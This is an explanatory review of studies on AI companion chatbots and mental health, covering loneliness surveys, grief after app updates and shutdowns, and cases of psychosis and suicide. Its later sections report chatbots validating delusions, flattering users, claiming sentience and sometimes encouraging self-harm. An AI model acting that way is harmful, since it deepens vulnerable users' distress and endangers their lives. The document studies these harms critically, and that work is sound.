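*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Of the 2,149 participants, 979 answered all four surveys. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 26% to 30% of respondents at each survey said they used chatbots socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were not companion users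 in a narrow sense.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, and the results differed.

| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more later? | Did more chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| A single question about feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader scale of social connection | Yes | No detectable link |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to how easily each measure changes. Feelings of isolation can shift within months, while the broader scale reflects a more settled view of oneself, which she would not expect a chatbot to change. Similarly, users in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots became slightly less satisfied with their social contact, although they saw people as much as before.

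The result could also be due to chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning that they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction made in advance. Exploring data gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by luck, and only one of the two measures suggested harm. The broader scale is also probably less noisy, so the lack of a link on that scale is some evidence against harm, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

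The researchers also asked about events that might make someone both lonelier and more interested in chatbots, such as a breakup or a move. Breakups predicted weaker social connection four months later, according to Hedrih, but such events did not predict more chatbot use. These upheavals are therefore less likely to explain the results, though smaller troubles, such as Dana's quarrel with her sister, still could.

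The finding that loneliness predicts later chatbot use is better supported, because it appeared on both measures. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, for whom the answer matters most.

### A year on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* covers a more committed group of users. A team led by Yutong Zhang at Stanford surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it, and the researchers scored their use as zero.

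Heavy use tended to persist and become more personal. People who had used the app 1 SD more intensively at the start used it 0.43 SD more intensively a year later. They also used it more for companionship (0.32 SD) and were more willing to confide in it (0.28 SD). Intensive users were more likely to still be using chatbots after a year, but people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to be. Among the 331 who kept using chatbots, the number who described theirs in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some people evidently start using chatbots for entertainment and later come to see them as companions.

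The researchers then looked for links between intensity of use and wellbeing, which they measured with six questions on life satisfaction, feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They adjusted for wellbeing at the start.

| Link with wellbeing a year later | Calculation | Size, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Early use, directly | | −0.03 (interval −0.13 to 0.06) |
| Early use, through continued use | 0.42 × −0.08 | −0.03 |
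| Later use, through less time with people | −0.17 × 0.14 | −0.02 |

The last row multiplies two associations. People who used chatbots 1 SD more at the follow-up spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. People who spent 1 SD more time with others had 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. The product is about −0.02 SD, or less than a twentieth of a point on the 1-to-7 wellbeing scale.

Reduced contact with people accounts for less than a third of the association between later chatbot use and lower wellbeing, and for only about a sixth among people who were still using chatbots. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong to attribute the link mainly to reduced contact. The total association was about −0.08 SD, of which reduced contact accounted for −0.02. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

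A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured later use, time with people and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey. They had not measured time with people in the survey a year earlier, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. Suppose Dana's two closest friends moved away in the spring, and she felt worse and turned to Character.AI. At the follow-up she would report high use, little contact with people and low wellbeing, just as she would if the chatbot had displaced her friends. The analysis also did not model low wellbeing leading to more use.

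Zhang's team tried to address the timing by simulating people's chatbot use between the surveys as a blend of their early and later use. Heavier use was linked to lower wellbeing in every blend, but the link weakened as early use was given more weight. This may be because recent use affects wellbeing more than use a year earlier. The same pattern would also appear if unhappy people were turning to chatbots around the time of the second survey.

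Only early use clearly came before the outcome. Its direct link to the outcome and its indirect link through continued use add up to about −0.06 SD, which corresponds to *b* in the first equation. Stable differences between users could alone produce a figure of that size, and the researchers could not separate out those differences with only two surveys.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also supports the idea of displacement. People randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for two weeks met more people in person and spent more time socialising. This makes it more believable that some Character.AI users see less of others because of the app, but it is little help in estimating how many.

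### The people who did not come back

The Character.AI study lost 743 of its 1,182 participants (63%), mostly because the researchers could not invite them again. About 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Of the roughly 480 people they could still invite, more than 90% answered.

Even so, the people who returned had used Character.AI less intensively at the start than those who didn't, had lower wellbeing, and were more likely to be single. Comparing averages from the two surveys can therefore suggest a decline that didn't happen. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second figure covers only those who returned, who were probably less satisfied to begin with.

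The researchers used a method called the Heckman correction, which works in three steps:

1. Use the first survey, which covers everyone, to estimate each person's chance of returning from their wellbeing, chatbot use, age and other characteristics.
2. Give each person who returned a number that is higher the less likely they were to return.
3. Add that number to the equations for the second survey, alongside use and earlier wellbeing.

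Suppose the estimate gave Dana only a 10% chance of returning, but she returned anyway. Something the researchers didn't measure probably brought her back, such as having a lot of free evenings. If people with more free evenings tend to have lower wellbeing, then people who return despite a low estimated chance will tend to have lower wellbeing than others with the same measured characteristics. The added number is meant to adjust for that difference.

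To work well, the correction needs a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Here that variable is the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted whether they returned. However, people who answer hundreds of paid surveys may have less money or spend more time at home, and either could affect their wellbeing and how often they see others. The results give some reason for concern, because people who were unlikely to return but did so spent more time with others in person.

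No correction can show what happened to the people who dropped out. Some may have stopped answering online surveys because they found a partner or a better job, and others because their lives got much worse. The associations in this study are so small that even a modest difference between those who returned and those who didn't could change the overall result. If early use were associated with wellbeing at −0.06 SD among those who returned and +0.04 SD among those who didn't, the average for everyone would be about zero. Zhang's team acknowledges that its correction can't remove bias from unobserved causes.

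### Adolescents and students

Much of the public worry is about teenagers, but researchers have followed very few of them over time. Nagata, Hur and colleagues call longitudinal evidence "especially limited" in their September 2026 review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, and cite only one study on depression and anxiety.

Huang and colleagues surveyed 5,057 Chinese adolescents, then surveyed 3,843 of them again about half a year later. Their average age was 13. The researchers measured dependence on AI with five statements adapted from smartphone addiction scales, including one about feeling anxious and upset when unable to use AI.

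| Link over half a year | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Depression to later AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety to later AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence to later depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence to later anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

The sample was large enough that finding no detectable harm is informative. The p-value for depression implies a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.04, so dependence on AI might have made these adolescents slightly more depressed, but not much more. Those who used AI to escape problems or avoid being alone were more dependent on it half a year later, while those who used it for entertainment or information were not.

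It is less certain that depression leads to dependence. Stable differences between people could also produce the coefficient linking depression to later dependence. If depression is steadier than dependence, which is plausible among 13-year-olds trying out new technology, those differences would produce a larger coefficient in this direction than in the other.

Huang and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that "excessive panic" about AI dependence was unnecessary when it comes to today's companions. They date both surveys to 2022 and count voice assistants such as Siri as AI. They also mention ERNIE Bot in their printed definition, but Baidu released it in 2023, so either the dates or the definition must be wrong. Either way, few of these adolescents could have talked for months with a companion built on a modern language model.

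In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students aged 17 to 24 three times in one semester. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. Hu found the link with lower loneliness among students with strong support from family and friends, but did not detect it among those with little. This fits the prediction that companions help well-connected people more than isolated ones.

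The study is too weak to settle that dispute. Hu tried the random-intercept model, but it did not reach a solution, so stable differences between students may explain the results. He recruited whole classes but did not record which class each student was in, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Average depression scores were almost identical in the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), yet 55% of students scored above the usual threshold in one and 73% in the other.

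In another three-wave study, *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, students who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, and in turn had less anxiety. The researchers don't take this as proof that dependence protects people. They asked about things like feeling insecure without AI and fearing being replaced by it, so students with high scores may be those who are busy using AI for their coursework.

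### Direction and size

The evidence that distress leads to chatbot use is more consistent than the evidence for the reverse. Lonelier adults used chatbots more on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, but use predicted later loneliness on only one. Depressed or anxious adolescents became more dependent on AI, but dependence did not detectably predict later depression or anxiety. Reverse causation therefore probably explains part of the gap between users and non-users in one-time surveys.

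Loneliness and chatbot use could still increase each other, but on average the feedback would be weak. If a 1 SD rise in loneliness increases chatbot use by 0.10 SD, and a 1 SD rise in use increases loneliness by 0.06 SD, then an extra 1 SD of loneliness would add only 0.006 SD (0.10 × 0.06) through increased use. These figures are similar to the coefficients from the adolescent and Character.AI studies. For some users to enter a spiral, the effects on them would have to be many times larger than the average.

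The small coefficients are also evidence against a large average harm over six months to a year. Selection usually makes chatbots look more harmful than they are, so a large harm would be hidden only if a stronger bias worked in the opposite direction, for instance if the users who suffered most stopped answering surveys.

However, these studies estimate only the further effect on existing users. Everyone in the Character.AI study was an established user when it began. If the app had made them lonelier in their first weeks, the researchers would have treated that loneliness as part of their starting point and excluded it from the estimated effect.

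Long gaps between surveys can also hide harm. Someone who became much lonelier in February and recovered by April would look unchanged in surveys taken in January and May. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, therefore recommends surveying young users often enough to catch rises and falls within the same person, and recording their chatbot use in much finer detail.

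## Learning from app updates, shutdowns and first use

When a company abruptly changes or closes a companion app, researchers can treat the event as a natural experiment, a change they did not cause but can use to estimate an effect. Users lose something, but they do not choose when. A quarrel with her sister could explain why Dana, the invented user from earlier, became lonelier and used her chatbot more, but it could not explain why thousands of users became upset in the same week.

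### Subtracting one change from another

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the affected people changed, then subtract how much similar but unaffected people changed over the same period. Suppose a companion app erases its characters' memories on 1 March, while a rival app changes nothing. These are invented averages on the three-question loneliness scale:

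| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the altered app | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Users of the rival app | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

From February to March, loneliness rose by 0.6 among users of the altered app and by 0.2 among users of the rival, so the estimated effect is 0.4. The groups did not have to start out equally lonely, because the method compares only changes.

The comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the update, but earlier months offer a check. From January to February, loneliness rose by 0.3 in one group and 0.2 in the other. If that 0.1 difference would have continued without the update, the effect of the update was 0.3, not 0.4.

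### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Replika forums on Reddit. A language model classified about 23 of 93 posts a day as negative before the removal and 141 of 374 a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. Over the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by 1 point, so the estimated effect was 12 points. With a different Replika update as the comparison, the estimate was 15 points.

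This is strong evidence that the removal upset people in the forums, but it can't show how much worse a typical user felt because it measures posts rather than people. Four times as many posts appeared each day, many perhaps from users who rarely wrote when they were content. If the usual 93 daily posts had been no more negative than before, only 42% of the other 281 would have had to be negative to produce the whole change.

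Posts containing phrases about mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The researchers also read 100 posts that appeared to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, but in 32 of those the user blamed changes to Replika. Some users evidently suffered, though automated counts of distress can be very inaccurate.

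Negative posts remained more common for nearly a month, until the data ended. On 24 March, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. The data did not include posts from April, which could have shown whether the distress lifted.

De Freitas and his team later compared this removal with OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, using 54,861 posts. According to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. The working paper's daily averages imply a starting level of about 25% for Replika rather than 13%, so the size of the increase depends heavily on how researchers select and classify posts. Among posts that expressed losing an attachment, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

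The larger reaction among Replika users fits the idea that people bond more closely with a companion than with an assistant. But OpenAI announced its update in advance and Replika did not, which could also explain part of the difference.

### Comparing the loss with other losses

De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 75 for a pet, 64 for their Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. Expected disappointment was 75 for both Replika and a favourite app. Users therefore seem to have meant more than annoyance when they said they would mourn. But the researchers recruited them from Replika's official forums, where devoted users gather, and the losses were hypothetical.

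In one experiment, the team randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. Expected mourning was 51 if the companion turned cold and 8 if it stayed the same. Improvements could also increase expected mourning. In another experiment, with 302 users, it was 40 for an update that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once and 14 for no change. Random assignment shows that the imagined changes caused the differences in answers, but people often predict their own feelings poorly.

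A survey soon after the real removal avoids that problem. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, reports that users who felt their companion had become someone else mourned more and had worse mental health. The perceived change could have worsened their mental health, but users who were already low may also have found the companion's new manner more jarring.

### Closures known mostly through testimony

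The Soulmate app closed in 2023 with a few days' warning. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. A few were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University. Banks told Scientific American that the users knew the chatbot was not a person (*What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, 2025).

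These accounts are vivid and probably sincere, but they are self-reports. Banks had no comparison group, and people who respond to a request to discuss a loss are likely to be those who felt it most strongly.

Most of the evidence on GPT-4o is also testimony. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, then retired it in early 2026. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) "cried all morning" after the first withdrawal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) also describes people with more practical complaints, who had built their work around GPT-4o and resented losing it without notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), an analysis of the campaign to keep the model, 11% of posts were about the campaign itself and 10% about users' rights and AI governance. Campaigners also have a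 reason to emphasize their suffering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer models were colder but did not measure users' wellbeing.

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). Here too, the available evidence seems to be testimony. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some teenagers described losing a way of coping and asked for time to adjust and for alternatives, though some of them still wanted stronger protection from sexual content. The ban could make a good natural experiment if researchers compared 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds who kept access. They would have to allow for teenagers who lied about their age, since the company enforces its limits weakly.

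Researchers had an even larger opportunity to study shutdowns in China in July 2026, when rules took effect against services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Sixth Tone reports that two big chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, dropped their companion features the same day. Ling and Zou (2026), in *After the lights go out*, followed 114 accounts on the social network Weibo from the announcement of Doubao's closure until 11 days after it. Accounts that had written more about companionship or farewell later wrote more about saving their chats and rebuilding the character. The share of posts with such language was 27.5% before the closure and 23.5% after it. But the study measured public talk, including reposts and news, and had too few relevant posts from before the announcement to establish a baseline.

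In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of companion chatbot users, many of them about companions that had been altered or lost. They concluded that the evidence does not support causal claims, and that reports of severe distress come largely from coded user posts, not clinical diagnoses. Some of the studies described users who turned back to other people after the disruption.

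### Reddit users before and after their first post about Replika

Starting to use a companion is also a change, but people choose when to start, often because something has gone wrong. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this by using matching to compare 1,984 Replika users with three groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither.

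They estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user from their vocabulary, posting habits and earlier signs of distress, and compared people with similar estimates. Automated classifiers then flagged posts that resembled those in forums about loneliness, depression or suicide. The table shows how Replika users' language changed, relative to each comparison group, from the year before their first post in a Replika forum to the year after. The first four rows are in percentage points of posts and the last two in percentage points of words.

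| Language | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Focus on relationships | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |
| Social words | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.18 (not significant) |

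Distress rose on nearly every comparison, and the agreement across three different groups strengthens the finding. The changes are small in absolute terms. For loneliness, they amount to about one extra post in every 170 to 230. The paper's relative differences for loneliness, 63% to 106%, look much larger because few posts were about loneliness to begin with.

Most of the loneliness gap came from a decline in lonely posts in the comparison groups. The paper's figures imply that lonely posts became only about 3% more common among Replika users, but 30% to 47% less common among the people matched with them. Replika may have kept its users from recovering, but matching could produce the same pattern. To match lonely Replika users, the researchers needed people from other forums who had sounded unusually lonely that year, and some of those people were probably having a bad year. If Replika users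 were more likely to be lonely all the time, they would recover less, even if the chatbot had no effect. The team checked for parallel trends using graphs of the previous year, which might not reveal this problem.

That explanation is weaker for suicidal language, which became about 12% more common among Replika users themselves. The main doubt about this result is whether posts are a good measure of distress. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on test posts, so their errors could easily outnumber the extra posts they found. People who join a Replika forum also start writing about a new subject, among others who often discuss loneliness and loss. Their language could change even if their feelings don't, and a greater focus on relationships could partly come from writing about their relationship with Replika.

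The starting date is also uncertain, because some people may have used Replika for years before they first posted about it in a forum. The team looked for users in posts from January 2023 onwards, so some may have joined the forums to protest about the removal of erotic role-play. Their distress would then reflect the loss of a companion rather than the effects of having one.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their study "cannot establish a true causality". Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* still calls it one of the first causal examinations, and quotes a co-author as saying that people "stop reaching out" over time. The posts studied offer little support for the co-author's claim. Relative to how often they started discussions, Replika users replied to others slightly less than two of the three comparison groups did, and did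 not differ detectably from the third.

The idea of withdrawal comes mainly from the team's interviews with 18 American users of various companion apps. One said that Replika was "enough for me" and that she saw no need for friends. Another used a chatbot character to rehearse a conversation with a friend, which helped him organise his thoughts. The interviews show that both happen, but not how often. The researchers recruited from companion communities, and the 18 users averaged about 6.7 on the three-question loneliness scale, above the usual threshold for loneliness.

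### What grief can show

Grief after a companion chatbot is changed or shut down is good evidence that users had bonded with it, but does not by itself show that the bond harmed them. This grief fits the month-long British trial, in which people grew sadder about ending their conversations.

Suppose Dana cries for two weeks after her companion app closes. She might be grieving because the companion had helped her through a divorce while she kept all her friends, or because she had dropped her friends for it. Researchers couldn't tell which from her grief alone. They also couldn't conclude that she was better off with the companion, since someone who quits smoking may also feel wretched for weeks and benefit later. To find out whether she was better off, they would have to follow her well past the closure and compare her with similar users who kept their companions.

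The grief is still a harm in itself, and a company can cause it with a single update. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se", but leaves users vulnerable to a company's decisions. If apps often close or change, the risk of such a loss is one of the downsides of having a companion.

Companies can probably reduce that harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that endings are sometimes necessary, but become traumatic when companies cut users off without helping them through the transition. In the experiment where people imagined their companion turning cold, being able to return to the old version lowered expected mourning from 51 to 39.

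## Investigating delusions, suicide and other rare severe outcomes

Trials of a few thousand people cannot detect crises as rare as a first psychotic episode or a suicide. If nobody in a group has a crisis, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3 divided by the size of the group. The French trial asked about 6,200 adults to talk to an AI every day for 28 days. Even if none of them had become psychotic, the monthly risk could have been as high as 1 in 2,000, or 50,000 crises a month for every 100 million users.

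Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate by comparing two groups, researchers would have to follow roughly half a million people for a year. Even then, they would probably miss many of the people most at risk, since someone in a manic episode is unlikely to sign up for weeks of questionnaires.

Researchers start with people who have already had a crisis and look back at what happened. They can learn a good deal this way, but these cases don't include people who used a chatbot just as heavily and stayed well.

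### Case reports

Doctors have published case reports, each describing a single patient in detail, of psychotic symptoms that began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", though AI-associated psychosis is not an established diagnosis, as the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out. Most of these patients have delusions rather than hallucinations or disordered thinking, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", according to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026).

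Pierre and colleagues (2025) described a much-cited patient, a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis. According to the summary in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), her illness centred on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. It began after she had lost 36 hours of sleep and resumed taking stimulants, either of which can bring on psychosis without a chatbot.

Other case reports leave several possible causes open. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot probably didn't start his illness, but it may have interfered with his treatment.

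Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she had a low fever, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion, which can point to a physical illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a case in which the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

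Case reports are good evidence that a chatbot can affirm a delusion while someone is becoming ill, but they don't reliably show how often this happens, because doctors write up the patients whose chats seem important. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, still wants more case reports, the first of three lines of research he calls for in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

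### Searching medical records

Østergaard's group also looked for cases more systematically, in 10.7 million clinical notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 on 53,974 psychiatric patients in one Danish region. A search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. The possible harm involved delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

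The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 53,974 in the search, but this isn't the risk of harm from using a chatbot, because most of the 53,974 may never have used one and staff did not routinely ask. In *New research*, a press statement from Aarhus University, Østergaard says the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff.

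The Danish count could also be too high, because the researchers included patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot. People with psychosis have long worked new technology into their delusions. A chatbot may have replaced the radio or television in a delusion that the patient would have had anyway.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. Chatbot use seemed to have made the psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and the other 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

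Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI and 18% of the ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but staff may also ask new patients more about their daily lives, and so be more likely to hear about a chatbot.

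The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off new ones in 3 previously healthy people. In 6 others, the chatbot was mainly the subject of the delusion, and one patient fitted no category. Twenty-five of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. These judgments suggest that chatbots more often worsen psychosis than start it, but they depend on what clinicians happened to write down, and nobody has validated the categories clinically.

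### Accounts from people who report harm

Medical records leave out people who never saw a doctor. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, about half from the affected people and half from relatives, partners and others.

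Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20%, but 126 accounts concerned ChatGPT, while only 15 concerned Character.AI and one concerned Replika. General-purpose chatbots evidently feature in most reported crises, perhaps just because they have far more users.

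The questions on the form influenced the results. Isolation was 54 percentage points more common in accounts from relatives and others than in those from affected people, and the form for relatives and others asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from relationships. That form didn't ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses, which appeared in 9% of their accounts and 55% of those from affected people. The overall figure of 32% for previous mental illness is therefore probably too low. People filled in the form only if they already believed a chatbot had done harm, so their accounts can't be used to test that belief.

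Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot said than anyone's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. The researchers recruited them through the Human Line Project, journalists, public announcements and word of mouth. A language model checked each message for 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict 78% of the time.

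Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages implied that the chatbot was sentient. Most chatbot messages were classed as sycophantic (the paper gives both "more than 70%" and "more than 80%"), but this category is very broad and includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener would. The share of chatbot messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, 37.5%, is more informative.

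The researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. In response to 82 messages about violence, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Affection from a chatbot may keep people talking, or people may express love once they are already engrossed.

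The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison logs. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and did not collect any from heavy users who stayed well. They acknowledge that many of the features they counted also occur in ordinary conversations. The logs are consistent with the formal model of belief spirals, in which an agreeable chatbot amplifies whatever the user says, but they would look much the same if the users had been deluded from the start and had led the chatbot along.

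### What company counts mean

AI companies can search the conversations of all their users, including those who never complain or see a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of three problems in a given week. The last column shows how many people each estimate implies, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

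| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Morrin and colleagues put the number of weekly users at 900 million by early 2026. If the percentages had not changed, 630,000 of those users would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would fall into each of the other groups. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, but researchers were still citing the same percentages a year later.

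These counts do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT. About 1 person in 300 worldwide (0.33%) has schizophrenia, several times the 0.07% of users that OpenAI flagged for psychosis or mania. Many people with schizophrenia are well in any given week or never mention their symptoms to a chatbot, but OpenAI could easily have flagged 0.07% of users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

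Some of the flagged people may not be ill. Suppose that 300 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detection system catches 270 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, that adds 400 people. The company would report 670 cases, or 0.067%, more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find rare cases.

The 0.013% figure from Bergson and colleagues isn't comparable with OpenAI's, although they say it "converges" with it. Their figure is the share of mental health patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked chatbot use to worse psychosis, while OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause.

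*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, came closer to measuring an effect. The researchers used a language model to rate how severely 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 could distort the user's view of reality. The potential was rated severe in 0.076% of them, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user. But the severe category also covers made-up information, so not all of these conversations involved delusions.

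The researchers separately looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as the user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations (interval 0.045% to 0.052%). They consider this a lower bound, since people who have been misled may never return to say so. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, and it doesn't account for errors in the model's ratings. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but by that standard, calling a moderate case severe counts as agreement.

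The study also found that, among conversations with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude. Attachment may make people more willing to believe a chatbot, or people may grow attached to a chatbot that confirms what they already believe. The link could also be partly an artefact, because the same model rated attachment and distortion from the same text and might have rated effusive conversations high on both.

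### How many suicides to expect by coincidence

Some ChatGPT users will die by suicide even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 1,400 a week. With 900 million users, it would be about 1,560 a week.

The global suicide rate may not apply to these users, who include few young children and are spread unevenly across countries. At 14 per 100,000 a year, close to the US rate, one would expect about 2,400 suicides a week.

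Many ChatGPT users who die by suicide probably used it in their last days, and some probably told it about their distress. A conversation about suicide shortly before a death therefore doesn't show by itself that the chatbot contributed. The chatbot's replies matter much more. A reply that encourages suicide is a serious failure whether or not the person would otherwise have lived.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, there would be about 16 more deaths a week, or 800 a year, spread over many countries. That increase would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation in mortality statistics. A 1% reduction would be equally hard to detect, and is also possible, since some Replika users credit the app with stopping a suicide attempt. Nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

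### Deaths that have reached the courts

The first death to draw wide attention was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. His mother sued the company in 2024. Most of the later cases concern ChatGPT.

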